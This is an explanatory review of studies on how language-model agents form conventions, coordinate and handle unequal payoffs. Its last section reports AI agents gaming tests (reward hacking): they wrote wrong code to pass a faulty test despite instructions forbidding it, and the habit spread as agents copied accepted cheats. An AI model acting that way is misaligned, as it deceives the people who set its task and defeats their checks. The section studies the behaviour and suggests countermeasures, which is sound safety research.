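The training data of language models includes a great deal about coordination games, probably including accounts of the naming game. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might be reproducing known results. When they described the set-up to a model, it identified the set-up as a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had worked, and predicted rapid convergence. They also argued that agreement is trivial if agents keep the last name that matched.

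In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the model had described a game between two players. They asked several models about this directly, five times each, and the models always answered that there was a single opponent. Advice for two players doesn't explain agreement in a group, because different pairs first match on different letters, and the group would never agree if every agent stuck to its first success. A memorised script also doesn't easily explain why groups give up an established convention under pressure from a minority, or why different models favour different letters.

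The reply is more convincing about which letter wins than about convergence itself. A group can converge when its members choose whatever most of their recent partners chose, as in Young's adaptive play, and a model could easily have learned that rule from its training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a serious problem for this kind of research. In their informal tests of the Ultimatum game in early 2024, most models said they based their choices on the existing literature. They chose a game with equivalent options partly because no text could tell the agents which one to pick.

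### Larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups too large to run directly. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible record, then had simulated agents choose words with those probabilities. The models were QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

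The winning word is more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups shown to 72, 98 and 100 per cent as the groups grew. A word that gets ahead by luck quickly fills most agents' records in a small group, but in a large group early luck averages out and the model's own tendencies determine the winner. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

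Groups didn't always follow their members' initial preferences. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models behaved almost identically.

Such an outcome may not count as a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests that require no assumptions about what happens inside the agents. Behaviour must become more uniform across the group. The uniformity must depend, or have once depended, on agents rewarding or penalising one another. And when researchers rerun the system from similar starting points, it must sometimes settle on a different behaviour. A large group that always chooses the same word fails the last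 test, even if the other word would also have been stable once adopted. If the two words were the freight companies' formats, the same company would lose every time, whereas in a small group early luck could let it win.

### Comparison with human groups

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve models with published human experiments. In the naming game, groups from ten of the twelve models formed a convention in at least 90 per cent of runs, while human groups always formed one.

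The models differed more from people in how easily a minority could change the convention. In the human experiment, the tipping point lay between 21 and 25 per cent of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and none of the estimates fell in that range.

| Committed share that overturned the convention | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
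| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| None tested, up to 40% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |

These figures are coarse because each is the smallest share tested that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. In a group of 24 agents, 20 per cent is 4.8 agents. If the program rounded this up to five, the true share was 21 per cent, at the edge of the human range. That range comes from a single experiment. The evidence is therefore stronger for a wide spread between models than for a gap between models and people.

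With five of the models, the agents also agreed suspiciously fast, matching in each of the first twenty meetings and always on the first name in the list. All the agents had seen the ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, these models took between 75 and 129 meetings to form a convention, but still settled on the same name. Copies of one model apparently share a preference for certain labels. Hayler and colleagues' light-switch game showed that agents from different developers can't rely on such a shared preference.

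Small changes to the prompt could determine whether agents formed a convention. Phi-3 groups formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described each agent's persona, and in none when a table gave the same information. Llama 3.1 8B never formed one with the standard prompt but always did when Bin Tareaf gave the agents a self-interested persona.

In a game where four agents contribute to a shared pool, people contribute more when they can pay to fine one another. But the same option lowered final contributions in four of the nine language models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. Designers therefore can't assume that sanctions will support a norm among language models as they do among people.

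All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and several are old, so these results don't show how the strongest current models behave. Newer models have also replaced every model used in the two earlier naming game studies.

Even without a record of earlier rounds, models can often find a focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from human experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players try to choose the same answer as others. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Asking for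 the most culturally relevant option raised the performance of mixed groups of models to the human level or above.

These experiments don't test fairness, because every match in the naming game gives both agents the same reward. They can show whether agents avoid waste, but not how agents would share the rewards if each letter favoured one of them.

### When each agent prefers a different match

Earlier language models did badly when players' preferences differed. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, now several generations old, did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but poorly in Battle of the Sexes, the older name for Bach or Stravinsky. It failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options.

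*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on a harder version of the problem, in which two copies of a model play a single round without messages, knowing only that they are copies. The paper scores each pair by its total reward, with 1 for the highest possible total, 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and −1 for the lowest possible total. In the Bach or Stravinsky table with payoffs of 3 and 2, independent randomising yields an average total of 2.4, which scores 0, and a match yields 5, which scores 1, so a pair that matched 74 per cent of the time would score 0.5.

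The two strongest models beat the benchmark in nearly every kind of game. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the maximum score in five of the seven. GPT-5.6 Luna reached it less often and scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in three games, including Battle of the Sexes. Several smaller models did far worse in Battle of the Sexes than if they had randomised independently. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, which in the 3–2 table would mean matching about 6 per cent of the time.

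Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the players' similarity. Copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice, which helps when the best outcome requires matching choices but not when one agent has to insist and the other yield. Larger open-weight models did not consistently outperform smaller ones.

A perfect score on this test does not show that a convention is fair. If both copies always choose the option that favours Player 1, they get (3, 2) every time and score 1. Sinishaw and colleagues use this outcome to illustrate successful coordination. The labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" can serve as a focal point, but then whoever is Player 2 always gets less.

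In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play games repeatedly, so they could take turns. In the Battle of the Sexes game, the two matching outcomes gave payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10), and a mismatch gave both agents nothing. Each agent would earn about 4.1 a round on average if both randomised independently and 8.5 if they alternated, while an agent that always gave way would earn 7.

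The models' coordination rates ranged only from 62 to 85 per cent, while their cooperation rates in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma varied far more. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 71.5 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano the lowest, 1.5 per cent. Affonso concludes that models from different developers have become similarly good at coordinating but differ greatly in how readily they cooperate.

That conclusion is hard to apply to the freight agents. The coordination rate covers six games, including two versions of Battle of the Sexes and matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which skilled players match only half the time. The nine frontier models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed programs. In Battle of the Sexes, those programs mostly stuck to one option or alternated. A model can match a partner that never changes its choice by giving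 in, so a high rate doesn't show that two such models could agree on which of them should give in. The rate also doesn't show which player got its preferred outcome more often.

Cooperation also changed sharply between model generations. It fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent in Google's Flash models. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those in the study, and given changes this large, its figures are a poor guide to how the newer models behave.

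A visible cue can help when interests partly conflict. Aharon and colleagues used the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players have positions on a board scattered with disks of different values. For each disk, both players say who should have it. If they agree, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Language models played against students' recorded choices. GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and the students 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but the students averaged 18.8. Telling the larger model to be greedy lowered its average slightly, to 27.3, and the students' to 31.5.

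GPT-oss-120B performed much like a player that gives each disk to whoever is nearest. That rule is easy to guess and prevents most disputes. The freight agents have no equivalent rule, because neither format is visibly closer to one of them in a way both would accept as a reason.

### Fairness that stops when payoffs diverge

Without such a cue, agents may treat equal behaviour as the fair solution. Yao, Chen and Zhang tested this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), using agents running on Gemini Pro. In one game, two agents each choose how much of a good to buy. The unit price equals the total quantity they buy, so each agent's purchases raise the price for the other.

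When a unit was worth 15 to each agent, two selfish agents would each buy 5 units and earn 25. If each bought 3.75 instead, each would earn 28.1. The agents began at 5, one of them cut its purchases to 4 as a signal, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent buy more, its partner retaliated, then resumed cooperating once the first agent backed down. Near the end of the game, with few rounds left in which to gain from cooperating, the agents returned to selfish play.

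Yao and colleagues then made the good worth more to one agent than to the other. While the difference was small, both agents still bought similar amounts. As it grew, they switched abruptly to selfish play. In their written reasoning, the agents had assumed that their partner's payoffs resembled their own, and had valued matching each other's quantities. They stopped matching when it lowered their payoffs too much.

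An example shows both why they might switch and what they lose. Suppose a unit is worth 15 to Row and 9 to Column.

| | Row buys | Column buys | Row earns | Column earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish equilibrium | 7 | 1 | 49 | 1 |
| Equal quantities | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 5.6 |
| Both buy slightly less than in equilibrium | 6.4 | 0.6 | 51.2 | 1.2 |

Row has good reason to reject equal quantities, which lower its payoff by more than 20. But the last arrangement is better for both agents than selfish play. Agents that consider only equal quantities or selfish play will miss it. They would need an idea of fairness that allows for different payoffs, such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, to find it.

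The cooperation also depended partly on the prompt. In the companion game, where agents bid for a shared resource, Yao and colleagues told the agents that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advised them to match cooperative partners and punish exploitative ones. Piche and colleagues, by contrast, had to train their models to reciprocate. Agents told only to maximise their earnings over many rounds changed their choices slowly, and their eventual choices depended on their random first moves. Yao and colleagues used a version of Gemini Pro that Google has since replaced, and they do not quantify the difference in value at which cooperation broke down.

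### A shared habit of cheating

Agents can also learn behavior from one another that improves their own scores at the expense of the people who set the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

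When working alone, 7 per cent of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The table shows how many agents cheated after seeing records with different numbers of accepted cheats.

| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
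| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The high starting rate for GPT-5.6 Luna came from one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they had an empty team record and instructions without the sentence. The agents seem to have taken the description of the check as permission to cheat.

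Cheating here isn't strictly a convention, because a cheat passes the test whatever the other agents do. The record shows an agent a method that works and suggests that the system tolerates it. Removing the approval helped only partly. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. One agent in 256 is a far smaller minority than most of those that overturned conventions in the naming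 game, though it had the advantage of offering the only code that passed.

The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

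Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of flaw, so the results don't show how often such habits arise in ordinary use. About four fifths of the 20,111 agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI has since released a newer generation. The contrast with Claude is based on one Anthropic model. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

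Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After reading a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before then.
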